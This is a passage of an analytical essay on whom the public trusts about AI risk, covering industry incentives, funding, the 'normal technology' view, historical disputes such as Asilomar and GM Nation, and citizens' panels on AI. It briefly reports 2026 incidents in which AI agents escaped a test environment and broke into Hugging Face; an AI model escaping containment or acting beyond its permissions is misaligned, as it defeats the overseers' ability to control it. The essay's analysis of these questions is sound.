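| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
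| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. An executive who sincerely feared disaster would keep racing and ask for an agreement, as would one who only wanted the publicity.

Steps that a company takes alone, to its own disadvantage, are better evidence. A company that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment, although Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the arrangement stays voluntary and under company control until the commitments are firm and public. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also promised that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research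 on making future models more capable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, was scathing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that it takes six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The delay could be even shorter, since Anthropic can use its older models for self-improvement research during each wait. Amodei presented the wait as a small first experiment, and it is weak evidence of sincerity because Anthropic gives up so little by waiting.

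The capture charge has better support, and it came partly from within the industry. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, who objected to letting a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on limits under a waiver from competition law. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed a letter that summer supporting open AI development. Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on models that anyone can download, but it did want a crackdown on large-scale copying of its models' abilities, and such a crackdown would hold back some of its competitors.

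Those who reject the warnings also have interests. The table draws on positions collected by Huamani in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) and by Huamani and Chan. The last column shows how each person's position could help their business, though this doesn't prove that the benefit is their motive.

| Person | Position in September 2026 | How it could help the business |
| --- | --- | --- |
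| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Evaluators inside companies, and agreed limits on pace | Limits would bind rivals, and Anthropic sells itself as the careful company |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress, with national safety requirements | Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Competitors review one another's models | An early look at rivals' models |
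| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body, probably funded by the industry | Influence over the standards |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Careful pacing, but not under a few companies' control | A place at the table beside the leading laboratories |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | No rules written by a few companies | Protection from larger competitors |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company ensures its own safety | No outside limits |
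| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No slowdown and no new laws | Continued demand for chips |

Each of the eight positions in the table would benefit the person who holds it. Discounting them all equally wouldn't help a reader choose among them, so the evidence has to come from people with less to gain or from facts anyone can check. Huang's interest is the simplest, since a general slowdown would probably reduce chip sales but could help or hurt Anthropic.

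### Dependence on a few funders

Some of the money behind the warnings has come from very few people. The Future of Life Institute published the letters of January 2015, March 2023 and October 2025. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company within months. Mitchell complained to Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters.

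Ahmed and colleagues, in their study of how the field grew, describe communities that overlap so much that moral convictions and claims to knowledge become hard to separate. A newcomer may take a course, win a prize and get a first job from people who already agree about the risk of extinction. A hundred researchers who entered the field this way would supply far fewer than a hundred independent opinions, as with the two camps in the calculation about expert disagreement.

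A defender can reply that anybody who takes an unusual danger seriously will get money mainly from others who do, because nobody else will pay. That was true of many neglected subjects that turned out to matter. The charge also doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio, who became famous for mainstream research long before they warned about extinction. Companies paid the employees who signed in July 2026, so philanthropists had little influence over them. Critics could instead accuse these employees of serving a company, which was the first charge.

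Skeptics depend on funders as well. Gebru and colleagues objected that academics rely on Silicon Valley's money, but this applies at least as much to academics who are optimistic about AI. Research on present harms also has like-minded funders, such as the Ford Foundation, which increased its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023. Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models. Few people would conclude from these ties that bias in AI is imaginary, and they should be just as cautious about dismissing the risk of extinction because of who funds research on it.

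### A narrow social group

*Nature*'s complaint about a homogeneous group has some support. Most of the AI researchers in the UCL survey were men, and so are all the company leaders in the table. But the whole field is mostly male, and Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun are no more typical of the public than Amodei is, so homogeneity can't explain why some of its members warn about extinction and others don't.

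A group's narrowness matters more for what it overlooks. People who have never had to appeal an automated welfare decision may not think to include such decisions in a list of AI risks. Gathering many signatories only partly solves this problem. The religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement showed that concern about superintelligence extends well beyond engineers, but the organizers had presumably chosen the subject before most of them saw it. Critics have a milder version of the same problem, because professors who speak for gig workers don't do that work themselves.

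In *AI as super-controversy*, Marres and colleagues (2024) asked British experts on AI and society which controversies had mattered over the previous decade, rather than taking the subject of the dispute from newspapers. The participants discussed disputes over facial recognition, a company's access to hospital records and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and often connected them to the technology industry's growing power over research. Consulting different experts thus produced a different agenda. Because the participants were also specialists, their answers do not show what the public would have chosen.

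In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a large body of work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models resist manipulated inputs and understanding how they reach their answers. They fear that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and turns people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Their finding weakens the charge that the research is narrow, but it may even strengthen that charge against the public debate, where the people who speak for "AI safety" seem to represent only part of the field.

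### AI as a normal technology

Much of the public argument has been about motives, but some skeptics have set out a detailed alternative view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They separate three stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations adopt the products. Adoption is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations such as hospitals and power companies have to test new tools, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

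On this view, people keep control partly by deciding what to connect an AI system to, and they can monitor it, restrict its access and switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation, because it may lack the information to tell, for example, whether an email is harmless marketing or fraud. They prefer resilience, meaning stronger defenses around AI so that society can absorb failures. They also warn that drastic measures to prevent superintelligence could concentrate power in a few companies and governments, a danger Gomez also raised in 2026.

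The speed of AI progress in 2026 doesn't directly refute the two Princeton researchers, because they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people come to rely on it. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with their view, because agents that escape a test environment can act without anyone having adopted them. Yet Amodei himself acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve. He and the two researchers disagree about whether defenses would hold against more capable agents.

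*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, treats disagreement among experts as a warning. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio fear superintelligence and LeCun dismisses the danger. The supplement argues that engineers in a mature field would not disagree so completely about what a machine might do, and that people who don't understand their machines perhaps shouldn't make them more powerful. This is a fair reason for caution. But if the field is immature, there is also less reason to trust Hinton's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 50%.

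### Attempts at common ground

Even in March 2023, the two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Both wanted companies to label synthetic media and answer for the harm their systems cause, and neither wanted technology executives to decide alone. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, jointly proposed three US policies meant to address both present harms and future dangers. In March 2026, the institute hosted the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters objected to replacing people at work and to concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

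Experts can agree on policies more easily than on priorities. An audit of a new model can look for both bias and dangerous abilities, but auditors must still decide how many days to spend on each. Some critics also reject this kind of compromise because they see the extinction warnings as part of the harm. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centers and military AI. Experiments have found little sign of such distraction among readers, but Lennard's complaint is at least partly about politics and business.

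Researchers have done slightly better than campaigners at combining safety with ethics, but only about a tenth of the papers that Roytburg and Miller examined did so.

### What the agent incidents and staff warnings changed

After the summer of 2026, people who warned about loss of control could point to real cases, and politicians quickly did so. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited both the escaped models and the employees' letter as grounds for mandatory rules (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, the sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

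The incidents needn't have moved everybody in the same direction. Suppose someone considers the warners and the skeptics equally likely to be right, and thinks such a break-in was three times as likely if the warners were right. The break-in should raise their confidence in the warners from 50% to 75%. Gebru could reply that people who expect "faulty, unreliable systems" would have predicted it just as confidently. Anyone who accepts that should stay at 50%. The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that AI agents would do only as they were told, but much less clear evidence for predictions of extinction.

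In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Employees who criticize their own employer are harder to accuse of marketing than executives are, which probably made people more willing to listen to them.

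Two skeptical writers questioned what Coxon was in a position to know, which was more useful than attacking his character, as others did. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, knew what colleagues were thinking, but that whether humanity would survive the next five years was outside his expertise. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen in his few months at Anthropic. The television interviews treated Coxon as an expert on the future, although his expertise as a former employee was on the companies, a distinction Collins and Evans would recognize.

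It is still unclear why the people warning about AI became more prominent. Coxon thought timing was a major reason for the reaction, since reports of escaping agents were already frightening people. Shultz observed that similar resignations usually attract far less notice. AI's abilities had also jumped that summer, two of the largest AI companies were preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic had proposed a way to slow down in June, before either of the politicians' statements. Any of these could have led journalists to call, and several probably caused one another. For example, companies may have warned more loudly because their models had become more capable, which also made the incidents more likely.

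The record is also selective. Published letters list only the people who signed, so 1,200 signatures could represent most of the researchers in those companies or a small minority. Reporters cover the resignations that spread online and skip the others. Wide coverage also did not ensure public trust, since most Americans still had little or no trust in the company leaders in late September, when their warnings were all over the news.

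Separating these causes would have required measurements from before the summer. If a pollster had asked the same people about Hinton, LeCun, Amodei and Gebru by name in May and again in October, the answers would show whose standing rose and among whom, but not whether the agents, the resignations or the executives caused the change. To find the cause, researchers would have to describe the Hugging Face break-in to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone whom they believe.

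## Earlier cases: DNA research, fallout on farms and genetically modified crops

It is too early to know how the dispute over AI will change experts' standing, but three older disputes have ended. They concerned genetic engineering in the 1970s, radioactive fallout on British sheep farms after 1986, and genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003. In each, scientists or officials defined the danger before anyone asked the public. Scholars study these cases partly because they were contentious, and few people write about technologies whose dangers experts defined alone without objection. The cases can therefore help explain how experts lose standing, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

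### Asilomar, 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The technique became much easier in the early 1970s, and some biologists feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The following February, biologists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to resume them.

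*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg chose the guests himself, mainly from the elite of molecular biology. The journalists had to agree not to file stories until the meeting ended.

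Four of the five subjects on the program were biological. The fifth, ethical and legal concerns, got little more than one evening, when a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about liability and told them that the public would insist on a say. Weapons and commercial uses were not among the five subjects. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this research alone. Participants received the letter but never formally discussed it.

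The scientists were already making judgments about whom to put at risk. At a smaller meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments. Nobody at the meeting represented those people.

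Even the scientists' technical expertise had gaps, because knowing how to join DNA is a different skill from knowing how diseases spread. At the 1975 conference, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that can cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience.

On the last morning, participants agreed that most of the research could resume with safeguards. Laboratories would need physical barriers and, for some experiments, bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside. Four or five people voted against it. The next day, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The scientists had hoped to show that they could settle the matter themselves, but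 about five years of hearings, town meetings, lawsuits and proposed laws followed.

The conference's defenders think the scientists' self-restraint worked. Researchers stopped their own experiments before anyone was known to have been hurt, accepted expensive precautions, and didn't substantially relax them until the end of 1978. None of the hazards they had feared appeared in the first 15 years. Fredrickson, who became head of the NIH a few months after the conference, admires the scientists' achievement but says this good record shouldn't count in judging it. That is fair, since the absence of a disaster can't show whether the precautions were needed.

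The conflict afterwards doesn't prove that excluding the public backfired either. News that scientists had halted their own work could have frightened people by itself, and a more open meeting might only have frightened them sooner. Surveys of trust in molecular biologists before and after the conference would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### A board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts

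One local conflict began when Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the research. The city council of Cambridge held two crowded hearings in June and July 1976. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reported. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents, to study the research.

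Cambridge Day describes seven members, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had experience in biology research, although one was an infectious disease doctor. They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, much as a jury would.

The members all recommended that the research go ahead in laboratories with the second-highest of four levels of containment, under the NIH's guidelines and some extra conditions of their own. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work, according to The Harvard Crimson.

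The residents had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, so giving the public a say doesn't always lead to stricter limits on research. But the scientists' vote, however sound, could not have given the research the approval it now had from elected officials, who had acted on the advice of people with no career at stake in it.

The case is better evidence of lay people's competence than of their priorities. The council had asked the board only whether the experiments might harm public health in the city, so the board too started from a question about safety. Its verdict can't show whether residents cared more about something else, such as who would profit from the research. The quality of the presentations may also have influenced the verdict. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favor had a more polished argument and the existing data on their side.

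### Sheep farmers and the three-week ban

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills, including those in Cumbria in northwest England. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. On June 20, the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales, and said the ban would last about three weeks. In late July, it made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

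The scientists' arithmetic was reasonable. The ministry had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of cesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the legal limit was 1,000. Lambs lose half the cesium in their bodies about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 that took in no more cesium would reach the limit in about 7 days. Even a lamb that started at 3,300 would reach it within three weeks.

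But the lambs went on taking in cesium from the grass. The scientists had expected the soil to bind it, because the clay soils they had studied do. Upland soils, however, are mostly acid and peaty, so the cesium stayed available to plants.

Brian Wynne, whose argument about how officials frame public controversies grew out of work like this, interviewed the Cumbrian farmers. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne describes several occasions when officials or scientists ignored what the farmers knew:

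- Officials advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. Hill farms have so little of this grass that, as one farmer put it, the valley would become "a desert in days", which would also damage the following year's breeding.
- Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would stop plants from absorbing cesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.
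- An official expected cesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed, such as straw. One farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

The scientists lost credibility partly because they had been so certain, and partly because they didn't admit their mistake. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The farmers then doubted the scientists on other subjects. Many suspected that some of the cesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Scientists said that the mixture of cesium isotopes clearly pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the cesium came from there, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

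Nisbet, who took part in later talks with the farmers, reports that they came to trust researchers from a local institute who visited the farms, spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty. The farmers remained deeply suspicious of central government. So they were judging particular institutions by their conduct, which a survey question about trust in "scientists" would not have shown.

A rival explanation is that the government listened to the wrong scientists. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had said so at the time, but that physicists dominated the official advice. If they were right, the government could have avoided the mistaken forecast by choosing its specialists better, without help from farmers, who were not experts on soil chemistry. But the ecologists might still have given bad advice about grazing.

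Collins and Evans re-examined the case and argued that the farmers deserved a hearing on technical questions because they knew hill farming, not because they were members of the public. That seems the better reading of the fence experiment, since a random sample of British citizens would have known no more about sheep than the scientists did. On that reading, the case is a weaker argument for consulting the public at large.

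Consulting the farmers didn't produce a quick solution either. In talks in 1997, farmers and other groups considered several alternatives to the restrictions and rejected many, so inspectors continued to test sheep before sale. The restrictions ended only after the food safety agency recalculated the risk to people who ate the lamb. It estimated that even those who ate the most would receive no more than about a fifth of the recommended radiation limit.

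Wynne's interviews are also limited evidence of lost trust. They took place after the event, near a site whose secrecy had already given people reason to be suspicious, and they don't show what share of farmers changed their minds. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical Times Higher Education review of a book that included the study, called the book's findings "hardly surprising".

### GM Nation, 2003

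By the late 1990s, British campaigners, shops and scientists were fighting over GM crops, and the government had recently lost much public trust over its handling of mad cow disease. In 1998, the government began field trials to find out how growing certain GM crops would affect farmland wildlife. An advisory commission said in 2001 that the decision on whether to grow them commercially should also involve a wider public debate. That debate, GM Nation, ran for six weeks in June and July 2003.

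*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the debate worked. Nine preliminary workshops, eight of them with people who weren't already active on the issue, helped decide what the debate should cover. Anyone could then attend open meetings or fill in a questionnaire. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to turn up, the organizers also recruited ten small groups to reflect the population. These groups met twice, two weeks apart, and their members read about GM and kept diaries in between.

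The official evaluators, including Rowe and colleagues, commissioned a national survey as a further check. The table combines the survey results, from Ipsos' *GM Food*, with the debate findings that Just Food and the organizers reported.

| Method | Who took part | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open meetings and questionnaires | About 20,000 people at meetings; 36,553 questionnaires | More than half opposed growing GM crops in any circumstances; 86% didn't want to eat GM food |
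| Small groups | 77 people chosen to reflect the population | Less settled views at first, but more skepticism as people learned more |
| National survey after the debate | 1,363 people | 36% against GM food, 13% in favor, 39% neither |

The open debate exaggerated public hostility, although the questions differed too much for an exact comparison. It still correctly showed more opposition than support. In the national survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, and 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health. Many people also saw possible benefits, and 56% expected some for developing countries.

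The small groups' growing skepticism conflicts with the deficit model's prediction that people will become more favorable as they learn. But only 77 people took part, they chose much of their own reading, and they met during a heated national debate. Without a similar group that did no reading, nobody can say how much of the change came from learning.

In a newspaper report on the results, McCarthy described widespread suspicion of the government and of multinational companies such as Monsanto. Scientists were not the main target of public distrust. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) also reported that people's unease went beyond the technology itself. Even a perfect safety study would not have resolved those wider concerns.

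The evaluators found that participants enjoyed the national meetings and thought the organizers ran them fairly and competently. But the participants weren't very representative, and the organizers had too little time and money. Hansard (2003) records that ministers extended the timetable by three months, but teaching material from The Open University still describes the debate as rushed and too late. A committee of MPs called it "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

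Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence, because the government based its later policy on other concerns. In March 2004, the government opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape under the methods used in the field trials, and gave cautious approval to GM maize. Three weeks later, the manufacturer, Bayer, gave up on the maize as "economically non-viable", according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Opportunity for rethink on GM crops* (2004). The skeptics therefore got most of what they wanted, but there is no clear sign that the debate was the reason.

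The government had good reason to discount the open meetings, which were full of committed opponents, but not the small groups, which the organizers had set up to deal with this problem. In *The origins of the debate*, some of the evaluators later took a more generous view, crediting GM Nation with getting large numbers of ordinary people to discuss a complex scientific issue carefully, which officials would have found unthinkable ten years earlier.

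### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Companies lead AI research, whereas most of the scientists at Asilomar came from universities and public institutes. The NIH could quickly turn their agreement into rules because it paid for much of the work. A government would usually need a law or a contract to impose rules on a company that pays for its own models. In this respect AI is more like GM crops, where distrust centered on companies and one company's commercial decision determined what happened to the maize.

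AI also moves faster. Cambridge took seven months from its first moratorium to a final decision, and Britain took about two years from the proposal for a GM debate to the debate itself. Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 covered at most the next year. A panel working at the British pace would be studying models that companies had already replaced. Cambridge avoided falling behind by stopping the riskier experiments while its board worked, which no single city could do for AI.

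The biggest difference between AI and these earlier cases is that some leading AI developers themselves warn of catastrophe. In Cumbria, officials reassured farmers, who could see within weeks that the officials were wrong, but a false warning about extinction could go uncorrected for decades.

Asilomar is the closest parallel, because the researchers there also raised the alarm about their own work. But when Berg's committee asked for a halt, the scientists stopped, while the AI companies that issue warnings have mostly kept building. These companies also tell the public that their products are useful and safe enough to sell. Citizens asked to judge AI would therefore have to assess both warnings and reassurances, often from the same company.

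## Citizens' panels and company exercises on AI

Organizers in several countries have run panels on AI much like the board of residents that reviewed DNA research in Cambridge, and AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. The results are only weak evidence about which risks people put first, because organizers rarely made participants choose between risks.

### How a mini-public works

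Belgium held a panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The panel met over three weekends between February and April, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how it worked:

1. Selection by lot: organizers sent out invitations and drew the panel by lot.
2. Balancing: they set target shares for region, gender, language, age and education, and recruited 60 people.
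3. Briefing: participants saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defense and the media.
4. Questioning experts: participants wrote down their questions, and specialists answered them the next day.
5. Discussion: small groups with facilitators talked through subjects such as work, climate and security.
6. Recommendations: experts commented on the drafts, and the whole panel voted on each message.

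Sixty people are too few for an opinion poll. If a country were split evenly on a question, support in a random panel of that size could easily fall anywhere between 37% and 63%. Real panels aren't perfectly random, since people can turn down the invitation. Balancing the panel corrects some of this, but the Belgian organizers still had trouble finding people with little schooling. Ten of the 60, or 17%, had gone no further than lower secondary school, against a target of 22%.

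To help people attend, the organizers arranged childcare, offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away, and let everyone speak their own language. Only three people dropped out. Such support costs far more per person than a poll, which is a reason to value a panel for its members' reasoning rather than its vote counts.

### Who picks the question and the experts

Organizers can steer a panel at every step, but they have the most influence when they choose the question and the experts. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for institutions that want to run a citizens' assembly, treats choosing and defining the issue as part of the organizers' job. Belgium's foreign ministry, the FPS Foreign Affairs, says it chose AI as the theme and ran the panel itself.

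Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much more critical of the Belgian panel, which they observed in person. The organizers asked for the citizens' view on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe. They object that this wording took AI's development for granted and gave participants no chance to ask whether it should continue.

More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. They report that the organizers thought participants had become too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. In one discussion of military AI, a participant pointed out that speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and a moderator cut the comment short.

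The organizers' report stresses that the citizens chose the themes and that speakers responded to the issues the citizens raised. Both accounts can be true, because participants had a lot of freedom to choose what they discussed but very little say in who would inform them.

### How the Belgian participants changed their minds

Participants filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end, scoring each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

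| Statement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Randomly chosen citizens can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The organizers think these figures confirm that citizens' panels transform attitudes. The changes are large, but it isn't clear what caused them. Learning about AI may have reassured people, as the deficit model predicts. But the late change of experts would push the scores in the same direction, and so might three pleasant weekends with attentive hosts. Without a control group, nobody can separate these influences. In the GM Nation debate, opinion in the small groups moved the other way.

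On the questionnaire, participants ended up mostly rejecting the idea that AI threatens employment. But the first of their nine messages was that AI must "help people without replacing them", and the text under it warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and a smaller budget for social security. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent the damage. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that they no longer worried about jobs.

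The other messages covered education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human oversight. Extinction doesn't appear in any of the nine headings, although human oversight is related to the loss of control that safety researchers fear. Participants voted on each message separately and approved all nine almost unanimously, so the order isn't a ranking. The Press Club in Brussels reported that the environment and deepfakes stood out as concerns that EU policy did not sufficiently cover.

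### Panels in Britain, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, convened the People's Panel on AI around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its 11 members followed the public events held alongside the official meeting. The organizers had their own priorities. Tennison and Davies, the group's two directors, argue in *Let's give people power over AI* that everyone should have a say in how workplaces and communities use AI. In *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, an account of a Connected by Data workshop, Freeguard (2023) counts the group's circle among critics of the summit's narrow focus on the most advanced models. An organizer's focus is likely to influence a panel's conclusions, whether the organizer is a campaign group or a safety institute, so a panel that starts from AI at work and in public services is unlikely to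 rank extinction as the top risk.

For *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, worked with local community researchers to reach people whom AI research often overlooks, rather than seeking a representative sample of the population. The 47 participants lived in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Asked what "public good" means, they talked about fairness, social connection and services that let people live purposeful lives. They accepted that AI matters to the economy, but they weren't convinced by programs that treat social problems as something for technology to fix. They wanted institutions to use AI only where it is necessary and works. O'Keeffe singled out some subjects, including facial recognition in policing and AI in social care, because feelings about them were strong, unexpected or divided.

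The participants also wanted AI to serve children and future generations. The study relies on description and quotation, so it can show how people reasoned but not how many changed their minds.

These results fit with other British research. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed 14 surveys, nine deliberative exercises, six sets of interviews or focus groups, and one study in which members of the public did the research. The studies consistently found that people welcome AI for detecting cancer but worry when it decides who gets a job or welfare payments, and that they want an independent regulator with real powers. When people deliberated, they mostly added conditions to their views. One member of an earlier panel on biometrics did not mind using such technology to withdraw money from a bank but objected to the police using it to identify people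 in the street, a distinction that a survey question about "facial recognition" would not have captured.

More recent panels have been larger than the British one but had narrower questions:

- In Ireland, a jury of 24 met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. It asked for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).
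- In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens spent four days on AI in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, as the EPFL AI Center reports. The organizers first surveyed 734 people. The main worries in the exercise were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.
- In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends in 2026 on how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, after discussing bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centers.

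Taken together, these results don't show that informed citizens put present harms first, because a county government can't do much about human extinction and a jury on healthcare has no reason to bring it up. The Swiss and Belgian panels had broader subjects, so they are better evidence that people don't raise extinction when they are free to choose what to discuss, but both met before AI agents became major news in the summer of 2026.

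### Meta's forums

Companies have mostly asked the public about their own products. Meta has run its forums on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using deliberative polling. In this method, according to Democracy Technologies, a random, representative sample of people answers a poll, discusses the issues, and answers again, so researchers can compare their views before and after the discussion.

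In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). The exercise had a big advantage over the Belgian panel because the lab also surveyed a control group that didn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Five points of the participants' increase would probably have happened anyway, because of the news or because people were answering the same questions twice, and only the other seven can be attributed to the discussions.

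Social Media Today reported that majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. A second forum on generative AI followed in October 2024. The forum covered how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users" and how agents and users should interact, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*. Press coverage of the results highlighted concern about chatbots replacing human relationships, a worry similar to the one Americans most often volunteered to Pew.

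The question about personalized experiences has the same weakness as the Belgian one, because it assumes that agents should offer them. Someone who thinks Meta already knows too much about its users would have to object to that premise before answering. The sampling and the control group make the answers more reliable, but they can't correct for a question that leaves out what people care about.

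### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic went further than Meta by training a model on public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the company ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles. A model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, an AI system judges which answer better fits a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's staff normally choose the principles.

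The team recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The team supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

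Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed ones that training on principles couldn't carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Removing these was reasonable for an experiment on training, but it shows how the method limits the agenda. Participants who were mainly concerned about jobs or about who owns the technology had no way to raise those concerns.

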